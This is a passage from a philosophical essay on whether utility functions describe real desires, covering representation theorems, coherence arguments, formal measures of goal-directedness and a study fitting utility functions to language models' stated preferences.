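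On this view, "she took the banana because she wanted it almost as much as an apple and didn't want to end up with a cherry" is a real explanation, and it could be false. We can look for evidence other than the choice, such as what she says, how long she hesitates, or how disappointed she is when the bananas run out. The advice to maximise expected utility also has a purpose again, because she may know how much she wants each fruit and how likely each one is, and still choose badly.

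If desires have strengths, some questions that preferences leave open may have answers. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, gives the example of the view that we should maximise everyone's total desire satisfaction. On that view, adding a person is good if their total is positive and bad if it is negative, so it matters a great deal where the zero of the scale is, and preferences don't determine that.

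Functionalists take a position in between. They think that utilities are real states of the agent, but that a state counts as a utility partly because of its role in producing preferences. Buchak counts them as constructivists about how we define utility and realists about whether it exists. From here on, "constructivist" means someone who thinks the numbers are only a record of preferences.

### Meacham and Weisberg on what the theorem proves

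Savage's theorem proves that we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser, with probabilities and utilities recovered from the agent's preferences. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) argues that it is a mistake to identify these with what the agent believes and wants, as a realist might hope to do. Being able to represent an agent this way doesn't show that the agent has those beliefs and desires, just as being able to represent a bank machine as a hard-working human teller doesn't show that the machine is human.

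The main example is Sherlock Holmes. His preferences meet the axioms, and he maximises expected utility. Then a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he prefers to keep her safe, and does so. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, but they no longer describe what he wants.

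The theorem allows an agent's desires and preferences to diverge in this way. Perhaps nobody's mind could work like that, but anyone who objects on those grounds has added an assumption about how the two are connected. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether that assumption is a factual claim or a definition.

The idea that utility explains choices fits people's actual behaviour badly. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. Many would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the drive and the saving are the same. We could say that such a shopper gets special satisfaction from large percentage discounts, but if we count every impulse and habit as part of what she wants, utility becomes, in Meacham and Weisberg's phrase, "just the residue of preference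 once belief is factored out".

Claiming that the theorem is approximately right about people doesn't help much, since psychologists have other theories that predict human choices better. A weaker claim is that the numbers would describe our desires if our preferences met the axioms. Nobody has evidence against this, but it is also unsupported, because a mind could come to have such preferences in many ways. If we define "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns, the claim is safe, but we are left with the constructivist's idle advice.

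The same gap affects arguments about how one ought to choose. Jones expects drinking a glass of old whisky to satisfy his desires better than anything else he could do, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. His preferences meet every axiom if they could belong to some puritanical utility maximiser. So even a perfect argument for the axioms would establish only that Jones should choose as *some* maximiser would, not that he should try to satisfy his own desires.

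I think realism survives this, though the theorem can no longer serve as its proof.

Meacham and Weisberg would leave it to psychology to find out what beliefs and desires are like. Thoma suggests that the realist could instead argue separately that agents maximise the expected satisfaction of their desires, and only then read the theorem's numbers as strengths of desire. This reading would depend on the separate argument, because the theorem alone doesn't justify it.

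### The same ranking from a different rule

The numbers also depend on the rule that combines them, as with the agent that took square roots before averaging. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) collects several rules that, with suitable numbers, rank every bet as expected utility does. In one of them, an agent's belief in an event is *b* = 9*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability that Savage's theorem would assign, so beliefs run from 1 for impossible events to 10 for certain ones. To value a bet, the agent computes *b* × *u* − *u* for each event and adds up the results.

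The table applies this rule to the agent from the previous section, who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and has utilities of 4 for the apple, 3 for the banana and 0 for the cherry. The last column is a special case of another family in Elliott's list. In that column, the agent's belief is *p*², but the agent uses the square root of each belief as a weight.

| Bet | Expected utility | Belief 9*p* + 1 | Belief *p*², with square roots as weights |
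|---|---|---|---|
| Apple if it rains, cherry if dry | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 5.5 × 4 − 4 = 18 | √(1/4) × 4 = 2 |
| Cherry if it rains, banana if dry | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 5.5 × 3 − 3 = 13.5 | √(1/4) × 3 = 1.5 |
| Banana whatever happens | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 3 − 3 = 27 | √1 × 3 = 3 |

All three columns rank the bets in the same order, and they would for any other bets. In the second rule, (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* equals 9*pu*, so every total is nine times the expected utility. In the third, the square root undoes the squaring.

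For a constructivist, the three columns describe one agent in three ways, and nothing could make one of them the right description. Elliott agrees about the first two. He compares them to two scales of length, one on which we add the lengths of rods laid end to end and another on which we multiply them. The numbers differ greatly, but each scale has its own laws, which make up for the difference. But the third column describes an agent that is less confident of rain than the agent in the first, with an attitude to risk that happens to cancel this out. If there is a fact about how confident the agent is, the first and third columns can't both be correct.

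So only some of the rival rules are a problem for the realist, and evidence other than choices might rule those out. Meacham and Weisberg mention the time people take to decide. You would hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on some absurd claim about a politician, but you might hesitate between two equally absurd claims. How long you take seems to depend on how much more confident you are in one claim than the other, as well as on which one you are more confident in.

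### A weak desire or a dislike of gambling

Something similar happens with utilities that we elicit from lotteries. Carla values an even chance of $50 or $150 at only $86.60, although the average prize is $100. To keep the sums simple, we assume the prize will be all the money she has.

Bernoulli would explain this by her desire for money. He proposed that utility is the logarithm of a person's wealth, and the average of log 50 and log 150 is log 86.60. But Carla might be like Buchak's miser, who values every dollar equally and still dislikes risk. If her risk function weights the chance of the better prize at 0.366 instead of 0.5, the gamble is worth 50 + 0.366 × 100 = $86.60 to her.

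We can test these two explanations with another gamble, an even chance of $50 or $200. On Bernoulli's account, it is worth exactly $100 to Carla. On the other account, it is worth 50 + 0.366 × 150, or about $105. If we let her choose between the gamble and $102 in cash, she will take the cash if Bernoulli's account is right and the gamble if the other one is.

Carla's choices between gambles can't reveal a third possibility. She may want every dollar equally, but habitually average the logarithms of the prizes whenever she faces a risk. She then makes the same choices between gambles as Bernoulli's Carla, and her preferences meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But she doesn't maximise the expected satisfaction of her desires, because by that standard the first gamble is worth $100. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz asks whether someone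 whose utility is linear in money, but who doesn't rank lotteries by expected utility, must violate the axioms. He suspects not, and this version of Carla shows that he is right.

A constructivist would say that Carla's utility is logarithmic in both cases because her preferences over gambles make it so, and that there is no further question about whether it reflects her desire for money or her attitude to risk. A realist thinks there is a further question, and has to look for evidence that doesn't involve risk to answer it.

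How long someone will work for money might provide evidence of how strongly they want it. Suppose Carla would work for up to an hour to raise her wealth from $50 to $100. If her desire for money is logarithmic, going from $100 to $150 is worth only log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58, times as much to her, so she should be willing to work for only about 35 minutes to get there. If she wants every dollar equally, she should be willing to work for another hour. This test assumes that each minute of work is equally unpleasant, however much money she has. If the first hour tires her, she may stop sooner the second time, which will look like a weaker desire for money. We could also ask her which increase matters more to her, and trust her answer more if it agreed with how long she was willing to work.

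### Preference as choice and nothing else

Some economists go further than the constructivists and treat preferences, like utility, as a way of describing choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without referring to mental states. The proposal was very influential, though economists have largely not followed it.

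Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a modern version of the view that utility only summarises choices. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of a sense of duty or after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. If the choices are consistent, the theory fits them whatever produced them. Requiring every chooser to compare how much it wants each option would exclude many of these cases for no good reason.

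Thoma's other argument is that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be the desires that explain what people do. We explain why somebody drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it. But the outcomes in decision theory have to include everything that matters to her, so the theory would give her a preference for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. She probably never had such a detailed attitude. Thoma concludes that the theory's preferences are patterns of choice from which we can infer the simpler desires that explain them.

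The usual reply is that we can't predict enough about new choices from a record of past ones. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his argument that utility, read as a summary of choices, can't explain a choice, predicts little, and doesn't constrain choices in new situations. Such a summary also leaves out how the agent sees its options. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, predicting what people would choose required knowing whether they had read about lives saved or lives lost.

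Beliefs cause the same difficulty in ordinary cases. A woman always takes the left-hand mug because she believes it holds coffee and the other holds tea. One morning her flatmate swaps the drinks without telling her, and she takes the left-hand mug again. She has reversed her preference for coffee over tea if we describe her options by what is in the mugs, but not if we describe them by what she believes is there.

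Thoma agrees that the theory must describe the options as the agent believes or perceives them to be, or a change of belief will look like an inconsistency. She considers the concession minor, because it brings in beliefs but no desires, and the beliefs needn't be detailed. That seems right about the mugs. But once we have to know what the agent believes in order to say what she chose, we can no longer infer her preferences from her choices alone. And two people with the same beliefs and the same record of choices may still choose differently later. If one drinks coffee for the taste and the other to wake up, only the second will be just as happy with a caffeine pill.

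### If we can look inside

If an agent is a computer program, we may be able to check what produces its choices. For example, three programs could always make the same choices between lotteries over an apple, a banana and a cherry, but arrive at them differently. Every probability in these lotteries is a whole percentage, so there are 5,151 lotteries and about 13 million pairs of them. The first program stores the numbers 1, 3/4 and 0 and computes expected utilities. The second looks up its answer in a table with an entry for every pair. The third stores different numbers and combines them by a different rule.

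For a constructivist, the three programs have the same utility function, and nothing in the code could show otherwise. Reading the code may still be useful as a quick way to find out what a program would choose in untried cases, but it gives evidence about the choices, and the utilities follow from the choices. Someone who reads preference as choice can say the same, but she also needs to look for whatever the program uses to register what its options are.

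A realist expects the programs to differ, and can test this by changing them. If we lower the banana's number in the first program from 3/4 to 1/4, it will turn down bananas in many choices at once, as an agent would if it came to want them less. Changing one entry in the second program's table changes one answer and leaves the other 13 million unchanged. Nothing in that program corresponds to how much it wants a banana. The theorem would assign it the same utilities as the first program, just as it assigned Holmes his old ones.

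A stored number has to affect the choices in the right way, not only exist, as the example of the thermostat with the disconnected chip showed. But a realist doesn't have to find a single number in a single place. A functionalist would accept activity spread across the whole program, if changing that activity shifted the program's choices about bananas together.

The third program raises Carla's problem again. Suppose it stores a number for each fruit and applies a logarithm-like curve to those numbers only when it compares gambles. If it also uses the numbers to decide how long to search for each fruit, there is a good case for calling them the strength of its desires and the curve its attitude to risk. But if the numbers are only used as inputs to the curve, we could just as well call the curve's output the strength of its desires. There may then be no fact about which description is right,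 even if we can read all the code.

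## Add the assumptions that let a utility function predict new choices

Even someone who thinks utilities only record an agent's preferences can use them to predict new choices. This requires assumptions that connect one choice to another, because otherwise the choices already observed give no information about new ones.

Suppose we want to know which fruit an agent would take from each pair among ten fruits. There are 45 pairs, and if we assume nothing about how the choices relate, we have to observe them all. If the choices are transitive and there are no ties, a ranking of the ten fruits determines every choice. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, finds the ranking from at most 25 observed choices, so we can predict at least 20 others. For a hundred options, at most 573 observed choices determine all 4,950.

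The saving is much greater for lotteries. If the agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, ten numbers settle infinitely many choices.

### One measurement and a prediction

With three fruits, a single measurement is enough. We set the apple's utility to 1 and the cherry's to 0, and suppose this time that the agent is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple, otherwise a cherry. The banana's utility is then 0.7. Now we offer the agent a choice of two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of an apple or a cherry, and the second gives a 60% chance of a banana, otherwise a cherry. Their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the agent should take the first.

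If it strictly prefers the second, the banana's utility must be more than 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. That contradicts the measured utility of 0.7, so the model is wrong. The agent may violate an axiom, its tastes may have changed since the measurement, or it may care about something besides the fruit. We could add the missing concern to the outcomes and find a function that fits, but the new function would not have made the prediction.

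If the agent does take the first lottery, that is only weak evidence for expected utility, because an agent that follows Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would take it too. For that agent, the measurement implies a banana utility of 0.49, so the first lottery is worth 0.25 and the second is worth 0.36 × 0.49, or about 0.18. We learn more from an offer on which the two theories disagree, such as a choice between a lottery with even chances of an apple and a banana and one with an 80% chance of an apple and a 20% chance of a cherry. Under expected utility, the first is worth 0.85 and the second 0.8, so the agent takes the first. Under Buchak's rule, the first is worth 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.51, or about 0.62, and the second is worth 0.64, so the agent takes the second.

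Real agents make occasional mistakes, so a good ranking can be worth keeping even if it gets a choice wrong. One way to decide when to keep it is to follow *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* and choose the model that minimises the combined length of the model and of the data described with its help. Ten fruits form 45 pairs, so listing the agent's choice from each pair takes 45 bits. A ranking of the fruits takes about 22 bits, plus about 5.5 for each pair it gets wrong. The ranking is therefore shorter than the list if it has three exceptions but not if it has five. A different way of coding the exceptions could move the cut-off, and the same page gives the need to choose a coding scheme as one reason to doubt the principle.

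By this standard, Shah's function for the twitching robot is useless. A thousand twitches without a pattern take 1,000 bits to write down. The function contains the same 1,000 bits plus an instruction to match them. Knowing its first 999 entries doesn't help predict the last.

### Limiting what utility can depend on

One way to get predictions is to let utility depend only on world-states. This rules out paying to travel in circles forever, as we saw with Ngo's traveller, but it also rules out many habits that depend on the past. Suppose a security robot keeps returning to the same junction and alternates between turning left and right. If the state is only the robot's position and the run has no end, no utility function makes left strictly better on one visit and right strictly better on the next. Yet alternating is a sensible way to patrol two corridors. We could add the time since the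 robot last checked each corridor to the state, but each such addition brings the state closer to a complete history.

Researchers usually also assume that utility is a sum of rewards for separate steps. Someone who likes variety and is planning two lunches might choose an apple and then a banana over two apples, and a banana and then an apple over two bananas. If *r*₂ is the reward for the second day's fruit, the first choice requires *r*₂(banana) > *r*₂(apple), and the second requires the opposite. A sum of rewards for each day's fruit therefore can't represent this liking for variety, which is a good reason to doubt that people's utilities are such sums.

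A sum of rewards rules out no behavior if we can attach the rewards to anything, as Shah's function showed. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, make the same point in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024).

We could instead assume that utility increases with some resource we can measure, such as money, when everything else stays the same. This rules out paying $3 for a tin of beans when an identical one costs $2, or paying pennies to get back the apple one started with. But we have to know that the agent values the resource. A bacterium needs sugar but has no use for dollars. Even an agent that values money may buy the more expensive tin because the shopkeeper is a friend, in which case the two purchases differ in more than price. An agent could also be very good at acquiring energy but careless about how it uses it.

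### When only the end counts

Wentworth proposes looking at outcomes far from the choice. He introduces the idea with a number game in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. Each turn, the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Points depend only on the final number.

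Suppose the player's utility equals the final number, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The best move is to 25, because the player can reach 76 from there but at most 72 from 70. A program can store such results in a table, called a cache, to avoid working them out again.

| Number with one turn left | Best final number |
|---|---|
| 22 | 24 |
| 23 | 70 |
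| 25 | 76 |
| 70 | 72 |

The entry for 23 with two turns left must be the largest of these four, 76. If the final numbers were worth different points, the entries would change, but the entry for 23 would still have to equal the largest entry among the numbers the player can reach next. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if all its entries satisfy this condition. We can check this without knowing what the player wants.

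Suppose an error changes the entry for 70 from 72 to 90. The player then goes from 23 to 70 and ends with 72 points instead of 76. But if we add 5 to every entry for one particular turn, the cache becomes incoherent and the player still makes the same moves. Wentworth's claim that a system choosing by an incoherent cache doesn't maximise any utility function over final states is therefore slightly too strong, and we have to check the moves as well as the cache.

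For an agent that always knows its state and the effects of its actions, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only if every final state has the same value. Suppose there are three states, and on the last turn the agent can stay where it is or move to either of the others. There are 3³ = 27 policies for that turn. Six of them, including always staying put, lead from the three starting states to three different final states. For such a policy to be optimal, each final state must be at least as good as the others, so all three must have the same value. Of the other 21 policies, only 3 can be optimal when each state has a different value, because the agent must then always go to the single best state.

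These restrictions apply only to the last turn. If the agent had ten turns and could reach any state on each, its first nine moves could be anything, because it could undo them with the tenth. Distance restricts earlier moves only when they change which states the agent can reach later, as going from 23 to 70 does. The claim also rules out nothing for a rock, which can reach only its own state.

The restriction disappears if the agent can earn rewards along the way. Wentworth explains in the discussion of his essay that any cache is correct under some set of short-term rewards. In the faulty cache, the entry for 70 is 90, but the best the player can reach from there is 72, so holding 70 at that moment must earn a reward of 18. The entry for 23 one turn earlier is 76, but the player can now move from there to an entry of 90, so holding 23 must earn a reward of −14. With these two rewards and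 similar ones elsewhere, the move to 70 that seemed to be a mistake maximises the player's total reward.

People probably don't care only about distant outcomes. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Wentworth with the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to always act honourably. Bob might sell his car to pay the bank, but refuse to lie on a form that would clear the debt sooner. If only his final bank balance counts, the refusal is a mistake. For the refusal to be right, the final state would have to include a record of the past, as with Anna's promise. A reader of *a simple toy coherence theorem* also asked why a superintelligent machine's utility function should belong to the restricted set, which the theorem doesn't address.

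### Comparing program lengths

We could instead allow utility to depend on anything but require the function to have a short description. This excludes Shah's function only when the robot's twitches have no pattern. If the robot always twitches left, the function "1 point for each twitch to the left" is short. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, adding a few lines to any short program that predicts an agent's behaviour turns it into a short utility function that fits that behaviour.

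The description therefore has to be shorter than the alternatives. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. One program for the robot could just print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and choose the twitch with the highest-scoring consequences. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this definition.

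The same essay gives another version of the test, based on the observer's time and effort. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but asking what move would win is usually better. Shah objected that the best model many people have of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet nobody should conclude from this that the laptop will try to take over the world. Program length depends less on the observer. It still depends on the programming language, but the lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

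### Orseau and colleagues on agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues made this comparison quantitative, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. They call a system a device when we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it optimises. They calculate how probable each kind of description makes a given path through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

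A device in the grid responds only to what is in front of it and to its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 possible situations, and the calculation averages over every way of responding to them. In a new situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the device has been in a situation once before and turned left, the probability that it turns left again is 2/5. If it has been there twice and turned left both times, the probability is 3/6. Each new situation therefore makes the path less probable, but repeated responses soon become easy to predict.

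An agent has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. It takes one of the best moves with some fixed probability and otherwise makes a mistake. The calculation averages over the four goals and over all possible rates of error. If the two kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | path) = *P*(path | agent) / (*P*(path | agent) + *P*(path | device)).

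The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

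The difference in each row gives the odds that the system is an agent. For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are *e*^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The inefficient path to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because a device would be even less likely than an agent to find that balloon.

For the random path, the calculation gives the device description a probability of 92%. But guessing every move with probability 1/4 would have scored 100 × log 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. The calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions is right, so the 92% means only that the device description was less bad than the other.

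Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on which agents we consider. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5 (lower is better), so the system looked like a device. When they allowed agents to change their goals occasionally, the agent description scored 30.3, and the same path became overwhelming evidence of an agent.

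This method avoids Shah's construction in the grid because the only possible goals are four places, so running in circles can't count as a goal. But someone has to write the list of goals, and a system whose goal isn't on the list will look like a device or a clumsy agent.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a version without a list. It includes every computable device and every computable reward function, each with a prior weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the length of its description in bits. One of these devices is an interpreter that can run any agent from a description of its goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. Shah's construction does the reverse, turning any device without randomness into an agent by adding a few lines. However long we watch, neither kind of description can gain more than a fixed advantage over the other.

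One possible fix is to penalise devices for their computation time. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising agents twice for the length of their reward function. The choice of penalty then helps decide what counts as an agent, which fits the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

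### Wentworth's shorter descriptions of the world

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) measures the description length of the world rather than of the agent's behaviour. In Wentworth's example, a code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and long ones to worlds that contain a pile of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore shortens the world's description.

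The best code for a probability distribution uses −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits for a state *x*, so likely states get short descriptions. To turn a utility function into such a code, we define

*P*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Σ 2^*u*(*y*),

where *y* runs over all the states. Here is an example with four states.

| State | Utility | 2^utility | Probability | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
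| Wooden frame | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Lumber | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Rubble | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The length of each description in bits is 3 minus the state's utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected length. For example, a plan that gives a house half the time and leaves the lumber otherwise has an expected utility of 1 and an expected length of 2 bits, while building the house for certain has an expected utility of 2 and a length of 1 bit. The same method works for any utility function over finitely many states, and taking minus the length turns any code back into a utility function.

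Wentworth then splits the expected length into the entropy of the result, which measures how unpredictable the result is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of results is from the one the code was built for. If entropy can't change, the agent is making the world look as much as possible like a particular model. Levine lists a related view of agents as active predictors, in which a goal distribution replaces the utility function.

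When entropy can change, this interpretation can mislead. A plan that produced a house half the time, a frame a quarter of the time, and lumber and rubble an eighth each would match the model exactly. Its divergence would be 0, but its entropy would be 1.75 bits, so its expected length would also be 1.75 bits. Building the house for certain is the better plan because it has a divergence of 1 bit and no entropy, for an expected length of 1 bit. Wentworth can keep the total entropy fixed by adding variables to the description of the world. For a choice between flipping a coin and rolling a die, we suppose that both happen and that the agent chooses only which result to use.

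The equivalence also applies to Shah's function, so it doesn't avoid the problem his construction raises. If the twitch that matches the robot's table has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The matching twitch then has the shorter description, so the robot is compressing a world that consists of its own twitches.

The number of bits doesn't measure how much the agent achieves, either. Multiplying every utility by 10 leaves the agent's choices unchanged but increases the gap between house and lumber from 2 bits to 20. If each extra paperclip adds 1 to an agent's utility without limit, the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … is infinite, so the formula doesn't give a probability distribution. One reader notes in a summary of the essay that Wentworth doesn't mention that the formula assumes a finite world.

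The essay suggests a test that a builder could fail, because Wentworth thinks of optimisation as something that works from many starting points. Suppose we fix the code for houses in advance, scatter the lumber differently each time, and still find a house at the end. Few policies would achieve that. But the test depends on varying the start and leaving the builder's movements out of the description of the world, and we could do both with an ordinary utility function.

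### A score for a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept Dennett's idea that we should attribute a goal when it helps us predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see where the cheese is and walks towards it 80% of the time.

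We first choose a target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and a utility function over it, such as 1 for cheese and −1 for none. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. These policies all walk towards the cheese with some fixed probability *p*. We then choose the one that best predicts the mouse, and compare it with a guess that gives every action the same probability:

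MEG = max over π′ of *E*[log π′(*action*) − log(1/*number of actions*)].

Here MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π′ ranges over the most random policies, and *E* is the average over what the mouse actually does. The best prediction for this mouse is *p* = 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log ½, or about −0.69, for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

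If we don't know the utility function, we can use whichever function of the target gives the highest score. The table shows this for two targets.

| Mouse | Target: getting the cheese | Target: being on the left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Always walks towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Walks towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always walks away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always walks left | 0 | 0.69 |
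| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always gets it, because a goal predicts both equally well. Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores 0 for any target it can't affect.

The measure avoids Shah's construction by leaving the agent's own actions out of the target, but this can make it miss a goal. The fourth mouse gets the cheese half the time by accident, and no preference about cheese predicts its movements better than a coin flip. But if the target is where the mouse ends up, which here is just its own action, a preference for the left predicts its movements perfectly. With a wide enough choice of utility functions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't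 be very informative to score a language model on the text it outputs. However, if the fourth mouse has a nest on the left and we only ask about cheese, we will wrongly conclude that it has no goal.

They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made an optimal agent act at random more often, its score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge of its corner. Agents that were optimal for the larger goals scored lower, because many more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the true one. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the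 function they were optimal for.

One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the agent achieves it, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the agent cares about anything later.

The score doesn't distinguish a weak desire from a lack of skill. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may want nothing else but have a poor sense of smell, or it may have a good sense of smell but not be very hungry. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a more recent measure that takes the agent's capabilities into account, and proposes judging an agent by what it believes as well as by what is true. Considering beliefs would help with a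 mouse that goes to where the cheese was yesterday because it thinks the cheese is still there. But someone would have to find out what the mouse could do, or what it believed, before scoring it.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. The two columns of the mouse table support this, since the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which target to use. But once we choose the cheese as the target, the mouse that always walks left scores 0, regardless of what we want to believe about it.

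A utility function that fits past behaviour may still predict new choices badly, and MacDermott and colleagues list this among the limits of their measure. Suppose the first mouse runs towards anything yellow, and the cheese has always been the only yellow thing in the corridor. Wanting cheese and wanting yellow things then both score 0.69. To tell them apart, we need to change the corridor, for example by putting white cheese at one end and a lemon at the other.

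## Test the claim on a language model

We had to change the corridor to learn whether the mouse wanted cheese or yellow things. Changes like that are easy to make with a language model, because a researcher can ask it to compare two outcomes, reword the question, and ask again thousands of times. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) questioned 23 models this way in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that coherent value systems had emerged in them. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a figure they derived from a utility function fitted to the model's answers to hypothetical questions.

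### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short sentences as outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and one about an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They typically asked each question ten times, then ten more times with the options swapped, and pooled the answers. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its probability of choosing the kayak was 0.8.

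They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The fit has 1,000 numbers to adjust, two for each outcome, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so it could have failed badly. The researchers asked about only some of the pairs, mostly those that looked close, and checked the fitted utilities against answers they had left out.

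Most of the measures improved with capability, which they judged by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Measure | Result | What would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Larger models gave more consistent answers | Flipping a coin, or always answering A |
| Cycles among three outcomes | Below 1% for the largest models | Random choices, which give 25% |
| Prediction of left-out answers | More accurate for larger models | Choices that follow no common ranking |
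| Lotteries | Closer to expected utility in larger models | Valuing lotteries far from the average of their prizes |
| Two-step processes | Larger models valued starting points more by where they lead | Valuing starting points regardless of where they lead |
| Open questions | The largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time | Free answers unrelated to the fitted ranking |

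A cycle rate below 1% is far below chance, but a coarse ranking could produce it. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes of the same grade. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all have the same grade. About 2.7% of triples do, and a quarter of those form cycles, so the cycle rate is about 0.7%. With nine grades, utilities that match the grades would predict about 94% of choices between random pairs, even though the model has no preferences within a grade.

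The lottery test compares the utility fitted to a description such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" with the average of the utilities fitted to the prizes. These can differ, because the scale comes from how much the answers vary, not from gambles. But the difference can be small merely because the prizes have similar utilities. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 0.4, on a scale that also includes the asteroid, expected utility theory values the lottery at 0.2. Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would value it at 0.1, and a difference that small is easy to miss when errors are averaged. A choice like the Allais pair would distinguish the two theories better.

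Some lotteries didn't state the probabilities, so the model had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by probability. This test needs an independent estimate of the model's probabilities, since any value between the highest and lowest of the candidates' utilities fits some set of probabilities.

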